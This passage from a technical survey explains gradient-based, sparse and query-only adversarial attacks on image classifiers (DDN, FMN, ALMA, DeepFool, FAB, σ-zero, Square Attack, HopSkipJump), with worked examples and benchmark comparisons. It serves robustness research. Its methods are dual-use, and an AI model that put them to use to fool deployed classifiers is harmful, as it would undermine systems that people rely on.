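- εₖ = (1 + γ)εₖ₋₁ if it is not.

At each step, DDN moves a set length along the cross-entropy gradient, rescales the perturbation to ℓ2 length εₖ, and clips the pixels. It uses only the gradient's direction, so it does not matter that cross-entropy can become very large. Whether the budget εₖ shrinks depends only on the predicted label.

The usual settings are γ = 0.05 and a starting budget of 1. On the toy classifier, the original image is not adversarial, so the budget first rises to 1.05. It then shrinks by 5% per step until it reaches 0.1349, where the attack fails for the first time. The attack then alternates between success and failure, but each pair of steps multiplies the budget by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each success is slightly closer to the original than the last. After 50 steps, the closest adversarial image is 0.1403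 from the original, within 0.2% of the true minimum.

In Rony and colleagues' tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps of DDN gave an average distance of 0.150. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave 0.154 after computing an average of about 36,000 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took about ten minutes and the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. On MNIST, DDN's distances were about 4% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack's.

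DDN works only for ℓ2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its rule has three cases, where L is the margin and δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far:

- **No success yet:** εₖ = ‖δₖ₋₁‖p + L/‖∇L‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This is the distance to the boundary if the model were linear.
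- **Failure after an earlier success:** εₖ = (1 + γₖ)εₖ₋₁.
- **Success:** εₖ = min((1 − γₖ)εₖ₋₁, ‖δ*‖p).

The first estimate is exact on the toy classifier (0.7/5 = 0.14 under ℓ2 and 0.7/7 = 0.1 under ℓ∞), but it is only a first guess on a real network. γₖ falls along a cosine curve to 0.0001, so the oscillations around the boundary gradually shrink. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, describes a different start, in which ε is infinite so that the attack can first explore without a limit.

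FMN also lets the perturbation be smaller than the budget, whereas DDN always scales it up to the full budget. Pintor and colleagues argue that this scaling makes it harder to find a good direction under other norms, especially sparse ones.

The step size needs care because FMN always divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length. For a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 1 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

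### Adjusting the penalty during the attack

The binary search in the table was converging to c = 0.056, the problem's *Lagrange multiplier*. This measures how much the objective improves as the constraint is loosened. If the attacker could stop at a slightly positive score, the squared distance would fall by about 0.056 times that score. Multiplier methods estimate it in a single run instead of restarting for each value of c.

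ALMA, from Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, minimises the distance plus a penalty P(h, ρ, μ). Here h is the DLR loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is correct. The multiplier is μ, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The penalty is

P = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0, and P = μh/(1 − ρh) if h < 0.

At every step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current h and moves the multiplier μ towards it. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at h = 0.5, so a failure raises μ. At h = −0.5 the slope is 0.44, so a success lowers μ. At h = 0 the slope equals μ, so μ stays the same.

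A textbook augmented Lagrangian method nearly solves the whole problem before each update of μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, but μ spiked when they updated it at every step, so they average its old and new values. In a run of 1,000 steps, the old value has a weight of 90%, so μ in the example moves from 1 to 1.11 after the failure or to 0.94 after the success. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% every ten steps if the attack has not succeeded yet and h has stopped improving.

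ALMA can minimise any distance with a usable gradient. Rony and colleagues also applied it to CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) introduces the other multiplier method, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD). The method weights the distance by λ₁ and a smooth function of the margin m, log(1 + e^m), by λ₂, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1. The smooth function supplies the gradient for the perturbation, but the label the classifier assigns determines how the weights change. The attack multiplies λ₂ by a factor above 1 after a failure and can reduce it after a success.

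The printed formula for this update is wrong, or at least incomplete. It penalises a changed label instead of an unchanged one. Reversing the condition makes λ₂ rise after a failure but leaves it unchanged after a success, where the text describes a reduction.

PDPGD is called "proximal" because of how it handles the norm. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives a provisional perturbation v. It then replaces v with the u that minimises λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂², where λ depends on the two weights and the step size. The table shows the result for v = (0.60, −0.12, 0.04) and λ = 0.1.

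| Norm | New perturbation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.50, −0.12, 0.04) | Cuts the largest change |
| ℓ2 | (0.50, −0.10, 0.03) | Shrinks all changes in proportion |
| ℓ1 | (0.50, −0.02, 0) | Shrinks all changes equally and removes small ones |
| ℓ0 | (0.60, 0, 0) | Removes small changes and keeps the rest |

The ℓ1 operation is the same kind of shrinking that EAD uses. The ℓ∞ operation avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner found because it lowers the largest entries together when they are nearly equal. With the same λ, it turns (0.50, 0.49) into (0.445, 0.445).

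### What each attack needs

All seven attacks use gradients and aim to return the closest adversarial image they find. A "step" in the table is one update of the perturbation.

| Attack | How it relaxes the label constraint | Passes per step | Main settings | Image returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Cross-entropy penalty with a fixed weight | Varies, because a step can include its own line search | Range of c, step limit | Closest success across values of c |
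| Carlini–Wagner | Margin penalty with a fixed weight | 1 forward, 1 backward | κ, initial c, number of searches, step size and limit | Closest success across values of c |
| Elastic net (EAD) | Margin penalty with a fixed weight | About 2 forward, 1 backward | The same, plus β and the decision rule | Closest success under the decision rule |
| DDN | Budget that changes with the label | 1 forward, 1 backward | Initial ε, γ, step size and limit | Closest success at any step |
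| FMN | Budget that changes with the label | 1 forward, 1 backward | Initial γ, step size and limit | Closest success at any step |
| ALMA | Penalty with an adaptive multiplier | 1 forward, 1 backward | Length of the first step, smoothing, step limit | Closest success at any step |
| PDPGD | Smooth margin loss with adaptive weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Two step sizes, initial weight, restarts | Closest success at any step |

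For the first three attacks, the computation per step is misleading unless multiplied by the number of searches. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues count all queries, including those in internal searches.

### How the early results held up

Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success for their attacks on all their models, and their ℓ2 distances were well below those of earlier attacks. Later tests included models that were harder to attack. The table shows the ALMA paper's ℓ2 results, as geometric means over four MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models. An attack succeeds if it finds an adversarial image at any distance.

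| Attack and steps | MNIST success | MNIST median distance | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median distance | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 40.2% | Undefined | 100% | 0.40 | 15,950 |
| DDN, 100 | 98.5% | 1.86 | 100% | 0.43 | 200 |
| DDN, 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.61 | 100% | 0.42 | 2,000 |
| FMN, 100 | 71.0% | 3.18 | 99.9% | 0.43 | 200 |
| FMN, 1,000 | 96.0% | 1.77 | 99.8% | 0.40 | 2,000 |
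| ALMA, 100 | 99.7% | 2.38 | 100% | 0.40 | 200 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 100% | 1.61 | 100% | 0.38 | 2,000 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack's geometric mean success rate of 40.2% is low almost entirely because of one robust MNIST model, on which it succeeded only 3% of the time. A single low rate greatly reduces a geometric mean; for example, three rates of 100% and one of 3% give about 42%. Running ten times as many steps made no difference. On CIFAR-10 the attack worked well, but it used about eight times as many queries as the longer ALMA run and found slightly larger perturbations.

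Even when the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on MNIST, the distances it found could be far too large. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, Pintor and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 4.22 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.23 for FMN, though they ran Carlini–Wagner for only 250 steps for each value of c. The DDN paper gave it up to 10,000 steps on what appears to be the same model, and the median was still 2.11.

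Tuning explains part of the difference between attacks. Pintor and colleagues first chose the best settings for each image, then repeated the comparison with the same settings for the whole dataset. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the Carlini–Wagner attack's median perturbation rose from 0.67 to 0.86, while FMN's rose from 0.61 to 0.67 and DDN's from 0.64 to 0.66. Fixed settings handicap an attack more when it depends on finding the right balance for each image.

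In the ALMA paper's ℓ1 tests on CIFAR-10, ALMA and FMN found much smaller perturbations than EAD. EAD's median distance was 5.44 with up to 1,000 steps per search, compared with 3.69 for ALMA and 3.54 for FMN after 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, FMN's median was 7.58 and ALMA's was 12.10, but FMN failed on about 6% of images while ALMA succeeded on all of them. ALMA also needed many steps to reach that median, which was still 19.79 after 100 steps.

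Matyasko and Chau report that their attacks outperformed the leading attacks under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They tuned every attack for each model, but they ran their own with up to 100 random restarts and then refined the best result for another 500 steps. They did not test FMN or ALMA.

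## Following the decision boundary and changing few pixels

A minimum-norm attack can estimate where the decision boundary is and move the input directly to it, instead of adjusting a penalty or a budget until the label changes. Up close, the boundary often looks nearly flat, and a simple formula gives the nearest point on a flat surface.

### DeepFool

The boundary between the correct class y and a rival class k lies where their logits are equal. If the logits were linear, the distance to it would be

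d_k = |z_y − z_k| / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the maximum rate at which that gap can close as the perturbation grows. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class and takes the shortest step, under the chosen norm, to the nearest boundary. It then repeats the process from the new image until the label changes.

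The nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. In the earlier example, the logits were 2.0 for horse, 1.0 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Suppose the gradient difference has length 2 for cat and 10 for dog. Dividing each logit gap by this length gives distances of 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 for cat and 1.9 / 10 = 0.19 for dog, so DeepFool moves the image toward the boundary with dog.

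For a linear model, one step finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The images labelled "horse" fill a region with flat sides, so a perturbation must be at least as long as the distance to the nearest side to move an image out of the region. This ignores the limits on pixel values, so the nearest point on the boundary may not be a valid image.

Curvature can make the estimate too small or too large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool with two classes is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the gap between two logits is (2 − t)² − 1 after the attacker has moved a distance t, so the boundary is at t = 1. The slope flattens towards the boundary, so every step stops short of it, with the first three ending at t = 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997. Because such a sequence may never cross the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the final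 perturbation by 1.02.

If the gap is instead 0.75 − t − t², the slope gets steeper as t grows. The boundary is at t = 0.5, but DeepFool's first step goes to t = 0.75. DeepFool stops there because the label has changed, and returns a perturbation 50% larger than necessary.

### FAB: a pull towards the original

DeepFool can also reach the boundary at a point farther from the original image than necessary. Suppose its first step changes two pixels by (0.10, 0) and does not reach the boundary, which DeepFool then estimates as the line 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 0.7. It takes the shortest route from its current position to that line, arriving at (0.148, 0.064), which is 0.161 from the original image. But the point on the line nearest to the original is (0.084, 0.112), which is 0.14 away.

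The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, computes both points and takes a weighted average. The weight on the second point is

α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max),

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current and original images to the estimated boundary. In the example, d / (d + d₀) is 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36. With α_max = 0.1, FAB moves to (0.142, 0.069), which is 0.157 from the original. The cap limits how far FAB relies on an estimate that is only accurate near the current image.

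If the label is now wrong, FAB records the image and moves 10% of the way back towards the original. This reduces the distance to 0.142 and puts the image just inside the correct class again. The next round reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.152, and further rounds move along it towards a distance of 0.14. (These figures omit a small extra push that FAB uses to cross the boundary.) Finally, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for a closer adversarial image on the straight line between the best result and the original.

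FAB also keeps pixel values within their limits when it projects onto the boundary, whereas DeepFool's projection does not. The exact projection takes about as much computation as sorting the pixel values.

Croce and Hein tested these changes separately on an adversarially trained MNIST model. Adding the pull towards the original image improved on DeepFool even without the backward step, and removing the pull from the full attack made it weaker. The version of FAB that Sheatsley and colleagues tested has no pull, so it is probably somewhat weaker than the original FAB.

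Neither attack needs a step size. Multiplying all the logits by 200, which kept PGD from using the cross-entropy gradient, leaves every distance d_k unchanged.

Each step requires a backward pass for every class, or about ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, without accounting for the number of classes. The DeepFool implementation in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lets the user limit how many classes it tests. This saves time, but the attack can then miss the nearest boundary, as it would in the horse example if it tested only "cat".

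### Brendel–Bethge: starting from the wrong side

DeepFool and FAB normally start at the original image, where the boundary may be far away and the gradient may provide little information about it. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. In the untargeted experiments, the starting image was the nearest one in the dataset with a different predicted label. The attack uses up to ten steps of binary search between the two images to find a point x̃ close to the boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original.

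Each step δ solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖p subject to x̃ + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, b · δ = −m(x̃) and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r.

Here m is the margin and b is its gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The second constraint keeps the new image on the boundary, assuming that it is locally flat. The third keeps the step short enough for that assumption to be reasonable. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, and would double the margin instead of removing it.)

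On the toy classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, the original image is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the attack starts from (0.8, 0), which the classifier labels "cat". The binary search finds the boundary near (0.69, 0.18), 0.371 from the original. If each step is at most 0.1 long, the next four steps reduce the distance to 0.281, 0.201, 0.147 and 0.14, which is the minimum.

The attack has no penalty weight to tune, only the limit r. Brendel and colleagues found that changing r by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the results by less than 15%, whereas changing the Carlini–Wagner attack's learning rate by a factor of ten worsened them by almost 50%.

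They tested up to 96 settings for each attack, with five repetitions. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.15 for their attack, 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, the three medians were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. Starting near the boundary seems to help most when gradients near the original image are misleading.

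However, the starting image matters a great deal. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani et al., 2024) tested the ℓ0 version of the attack with and without a misclassified image to start from. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeded on 100% of images when given a starting image but on only 14.7% without one, because it often failed to find a starting point by itself. On one MNIST model, it succeeded on every image either way, but supplying a starting image raised the median number of changed values from 18 to 89.

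### Why counting gives no gradient

Under ℓ0, changing a pixel value by 0.001 counts as much as changing it by 1. The count goes from 0 to 1 when the value changes at all and then stays there, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Finding the smallest set of values to change is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The problem is easy for the four-pixel linear example, where changing one pixel was enough, but practical attacks have to approximate the solution. They can choose values one or two at a time, minimise ℓ1 instead, or replace the count with a smooth function.

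### JSMA: choosing pixels by their derivatives

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses pixels directly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) score each pixel by how brightening it changes the classifier's outputs. For a target class t, let a be the derivative of the target's output F_t with respect to the pixel, and b the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score is a · |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise. Brightening a high-scoring pixel therefore raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the others. A second map reverses both sign conditions to find pixels to darken.

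Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so JSMA searches for pairs that do. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. JSMA turns the best pair fully on, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the model outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

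This example works only if the outputs are logits. Probabilities always add up to 1, so b would equal −a, and neither pixel in the example could exist. The score of a promising pixel would be a², and no second pixel would be needed to correct it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the original attack used logits and that Carlini and Wagner's variant used probabilities, so the two versions can choose different pixels.

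On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen target in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The search over pairs does not scale well to larger images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of values, and a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 colour pixels has more than 11 billion. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) presents later versions that are more flexible, including one that needs no target class.

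### DeepFool as an interchangeable part

Sheatsley and colleagues turn DeepFool's projection into a saliency map, like JSMA's. With k as the class with the nearest boundary and g = ∇z_y − ∇z_k, the map is

|z_y − z_k| / ‖g‖_q^q · |g|^(q−1) · sign(g),

where the power and the sign apply to each entry separately. The result has the same shape as an ordinary gradient, so Adam can follow it, for example, or the ℓ0 rule can keep only its largest entry.

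Their printed formula omits the absolute value around g, presumably a misprint. As written, it would make every entry nonnegative under ℓ2, so the map could not show which pixels to raise and which to lower.

They report that ℓ0 attacks on MNIST almost always did better with DeepFool's map, or with no map, than with JSMA's. But later in the paper they say that JSMA's map is likely to beat DeepFool's in this setting.

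### SparseFool: one value at a time

A natural way to get a sparse perturbation is to run DeepFool under ℓ1, so that each step changes only one value. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried this on an ImageNet network in *SparseFool*. The attack fooled the network on almost every image while changing only 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. Clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping at every step did not help either.

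SparseFool accounts for the limits on pixel values during the search. It first runs ℓ2 DeepFool to find a point on the boundary and computes the gradient difference w there. It then treats the boundary as a plane perpendicular to w and changes the value with the largest weight in w until the image reaches the plane. If that value reaches its limit first, SparseFool leaves it there and changes the value with the next largest weight.

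Suppose the score has to fall by 0.5, and the two largest weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The input value with the larger weight is 0.5, so lowering it to zero reduces the score by only 0.4. SparseFool then lowers the second value by 0.25 to reduce the score by the remaining 0.1. ℓ1 DeepFool would instead lower the first value to −0.125, and clipping it to zero would undo part of the change.

Treating the decision boundary as a flat plane is riskier for sparse attacks than for dense ones. An ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 typically changes each value by at most 8/255, while a sparse attack may change one from 0 to 1, moving the image far from where the attack estimated the boundary. If the classifier still predicts the correct label when the image reaches the plane, SparseFool estimates a new boundary and repeats. It can also aim beyond the plane by a factor λ. A larger λ makes the attack succeed more often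 and in fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA on VGG-19, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels and took 0.34 seconds per image, while JSMA changed 2.25% and took 6.28 seconds. The comparison puts JSMA at a slight disadvantage, because it aimed at a random target class even though any wrong label counted as a success.

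SparseFool did much worse in tests by Brendel and colleagues. They report that its median perturbation changed every value in the image on all five models for which they give a result, including Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. Brendel and colleagues' own attack changed 0.23% of the values on that model, or about seven. SparseFool's result is hard to reconcile with that of Modas and colleagues, who needed to change only 2.44% of the pixels on an adversarially trained network of their own. Different settings or code may be responsible, but a perturbation that changes every value suggests that SparseFool ran out of values to change before it reached its plane.

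### σ-zero: a smooth count

σ-zero replaces the count with a function that has a gradient:

minimise L(x + δ, y) + (1/d) Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

With the usual σ of 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.01. The gradient of this smooth count is largest for changes of about 0.02 and very small for large ones, so minimizing the count mainly shrinks small changes and has little effect on large ones.

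L equals the margin plus 1 while the label is correct, and zero once the label is wrong. The added 1 does not affect the gradient. Until the label changes, the gradient steps mainly reduce the margin. After that, only the smooth count has a nonzero gradient, so the steps make the perturbation sparser until the label becomes correct again. Because of this alternation, the attack does not need to search over c as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

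The smooth count is not enough by itself. Without a further step, Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero changed every value by a small amount. They therefore set all changes below a threshold τ to zero in every iteration. For example, suppose three values of an image are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient is (2.0, −0.8, 0.3). The first iteration goes as follows:

1. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, which gives (1, −0.4, 0.15).
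2. Move against it with a step size η of 1, and clip the image to the valid range. The changes are (−0.9, 0.4, −0.15), because the first value cannot fall by more than 0.9.
3. Set changes smaller than τ, which starts at 0.3, to zero. This leaves (−0.9, 0.4, 0).
4. Reduce η slightly. If the label is wrong, raise τ by 0.01η to make the next perturbation sparser. If it is still correct, lower τ by the same amount.
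5. If the label is wrong and the perturbation changes fewer values than any earlier success, save it.

The table gives results from Cinà and colleagues for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and an ordinary ImageNet network, with up to 1,000 iterations. They count each colour value separately. EAD and SparseFool minimise ℓ1, which puts them at a disadvantage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median values changed | CIFAR-10: seconds per image | ImageNet: median values changed | ImageNet: seconds per image |
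|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 11.31 | Not tested | Not tested |
| EAD | 90 | 1.92 | 460 | 4.13 |
| PDPGD | 63 | 0.64 | Not tested | Not tested |
| FMN | 26 | 0.59 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Brendel–Bethge, misclassified start | 16 | 4.68 | 7 | 231.67 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 | 5 | 1.18 |

SparseFool succeeded on 56% of the CIFAR-10 images, and all the other attacks succeeded on every image. Brendel–Bethge came closest to σ-zero but took almost 200 times as long on ImageNet. Both used about 2,000 queries per image, so the extra time must come from computation outside the network. Brendel and colleagues had said that solving for each step added little to the running time, but that was not the case here.

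σ-zero's lead was smaller on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, where it changed a median of 32 values and Brendel–Bethge changed 34. All the attacks ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped some of the others.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, and report that it lost on only one model, by a slight margin. Their table for MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, shows it losing on two. The table covers six models at budgets of 24, 50 and 100 values, and another attack had a higher success rate in four of the 18 cases. Three were on the CIFAR-10 model they mention, where a sparse version of PGD did better by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The fourth was on an MNIST model with a budget of 24 values, where σ-zero succeeded on 98.1% of images and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, succeeded on 98.9%.

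## Search using only the model's outputs

A white-box attacker can compute how each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image affects the loss with a single backward pass. An attacker without the model's weights has to work this out by submitting altered images and comparing the outputs. Search-based attacks differ mainly in which images they submit and how much information they get from each output.

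An attacker can learn almost as much from probabilities as from logits. The logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker can compute the margin unless the model rounds its outputs too coarsely. In the earlier example, the model gave 66% to "horse" and 24% to "cat", so the margin is ln(0.66 / 0.24), or about 1.0.

### Estimating the gradient

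ZOO, short for "zeroth-order optimisation", estimates one entry of the gradient at a time:

ĝᵢ = [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ changes only value i, and h is a small step. On the toy classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, raising and lowering the first pixel of (0.5, 0.5) by 0.01 gives scores of 0.73 and 0.67. The estimate is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, which is exact because the classifier is linear.

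Estimating each entry of the gradient takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Ten full estimates for CIFAR-10 would take 61,440 queries, while ten steps of white-box PGD take 20. ZOO therefore estimates and updates only a small random batch of values at each step. It is a minimum-norm attack because it minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective, but it estimates the gradients from outputs. Wojciech Zarzecki and Jarosław Arabas report in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that a later version, AutoZOOM, cut the number of queries by 93% by searching a compressed form of the perturbation.

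The NES attack, named after "natural evolution strategies", changes every value at once in random directions:

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σⱼ [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ.

Each of the m vectors uⱼ has normally distributed random entries, and σ is a small step. The estimate takes 2m queries, regardless of image size. Suppose the two random directions on the toy classifier are (1, 1) and (1, −0.5). The score rises at a rate of 7 along the first and 1 along the second. The estimate is therefore the average of (7, 7) and (1, −0.5), which is (4, 3.25), compared with the true gradient of (3, 4). The attacker can then use the estimate in PGD in place of a gradient from a backward pass.

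The estimate is poor when there are far fewer directions than values. For a linear loss and 25 pairs of queries on a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(25 / 3,097) = 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Applying ZOO's formula to 25 randomly chosen values takes the same 50 queries and gives about the same similarity.

NES has the advantage under ℓ∞, where the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the true entries are roughly normally distributed, the estimate gets only about 53% of the signs right, but a step that changes all 3,072 values still has about 9% of the effect of a step with the exact signs. Changing only the 25 values that ZOO measured, each by the same amount, has 0.8% of the effect. A few NES steps may be enough to fool an ordinary model. According to Zarzecki and Arabas, NES needs 100 to 1,000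 times fewer queries than estimates made one value at a time.

### Keeping whatever helps

SimBA, the "simple black-box attack", searches without estimating a gradient. It picks a random direction from a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as those that each change a single value in the image. It adds a step in that direction and keeps the result if the correct class becomes less probable. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another direction. Each direction therefore takes one or two queries.

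Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the perturbation after T accepted steps of length η has an ℓ2 norm of η√T, ignoring any clipping. With steps of length 0.2, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows 25 accepted steps. SimBA can also use smooth wave patterns that spread across the image instead of changing individual pixel values.

*Square Attack* (2019), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a random search that changes whole squares. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

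1. **Start:** Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by ε up or down at random.
2. **Proposal:** Choose a square at a random position. Within it, replace the current change in each colour channel with +ε or −ε, again at random, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. **Acceptance:** Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise restore the previous image.
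4. **Schedule:** Make the squares smaller at set points during the search. Stop when the margin is negative or the queries run out.

In a common setting, the squares initially cover 5% of the image, which is 7 × 7 pixels for CIFAR-10. There are 676 possible positions and eight combinations of colour shifts, which gives 5,408 proposals, and each query tests one of them.

The four pixels in the earlier example, which has weights (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and a score of 0.4, can be treated as a 2 × 2 grey image. The table shows a possible run with ε = 0.3 and one-pixel squares.

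| Query | Proposal | Perturbation tested | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial stripes | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.76 | Starting point |
| 2 | Darken the first pixel | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.28 | Accept |
| 3 | Brighten the fourth pixel | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | Reject |
| 4 | Brighten the second pixel | (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.04 | Accept |
| 5 | Darken the third pixel | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | −0.08 | Accept, and the label is wrong |

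The random start made the image harder to misclassify, but three accepted changes reversed that effect. The resulting perturbation is the one the fast gradient sign method would choose.

Every change is the full ε up or down, apart from clipping. For a linear loss, the best ℓ∞ perturbation has this form, so the search doesn't use queries on smaller changes. The squares help because the filters in a convolutional network respond to small patches. A uniform change to a patch can shift a filter's output a lot, while scattered random changes mostly cancel. *Square Attack* reports that on ImageNet, its untargeted attack was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as the best earlier methods.

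### Populations of candidates

Evolutionary attacks keep several candidate perturbations at once. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, favours those that give the target class a high probability, combines pairs of them by taking some values from each, and adds random changes. It always keeps the best candidate for the next generation.

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution. Each candidate has five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. To make a new candidate, the attack takes one existing candidate and adds half the difference between two others. If the three positions are (10, 12), (20, 6) and (14, 10), the new position is (13, 10), and the colours combine in the same way. The new candidate replaces its parent if it does better.

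Searching over five numbers is much easier than searching over 3,072, but the attack can succeed only if changing a single pixel is enough. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible combinations of pixel position and colour, so testing them all is impractical.

### Starting from a wrong label

A label shows no progress until it changes, so decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, or from a picture of the target class in a targeted attack. The attacker then only has to bring this image closer to the original while keeping it adversarial. At the decision boundary, about half of all small random changes alter the label, so each query is informative.

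Boundary Attack takes a random walk along the boundary. At each step, it moves sideways at a constant distance from the original, then a little towards it. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new image. It takes longer steps when most attempts succeed and shorter ones when most fail. If each accepted step reduces the distance by 1%, the attack needs about 230 accepted steps to reduce it to a tenth. It picks the direction of each sideways step at random and doesn't use earlier labels to choose a better one.

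HopSkipJump uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Binary search between the misclassified image and the original finds a point x̃ just on the misclassified side.
2. **Estimate the gradient.** The attack queries B images x̃ + ruᵦ, where each uᵦ is a random direction of length 1 and r is a small radius. With φᵦ = 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and φ̄ as the average, the estimate is ĝ = (1 / (B − 1)) Σ (φᵦ − φ̄) uᵦ.
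3. **Step away from the boundary.** The attack moves in the direction of ĝ, further into the misclassified region. In round t, it first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halves it until the label is wrong.

The next binary search runs from this new image towards the original and usually finds a boundary point closer to the original than the previous one. Starting from the same "cat" image as in the Brendel–Bethge example, (0.8, 0), the first search finds a point on the toy classifier's boundary at distance 0.371 from the original. With exact gradient directions, the distance falls to 0.167 after one round and 0.149 after two. The minimum possible distance is 0.14.

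Subtracting φ̄ corrects for x̃ being slightly inside the misclassified region, where more than half of the random changes leave the label wrong.

Labels at the boundary are surprisingly informative about the gradient. If the boundary is flat near x̃, 100 labels give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Comparing the scores of 100 random changes with the score at x̃ would give about 0.18. HopSkipJump is limited more by having to return to the boundary repeatedly and make a new estimate each time. It commonly uses 100√t queries for the estimate in round t, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows about 27 rounds.

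### BlackboxBench

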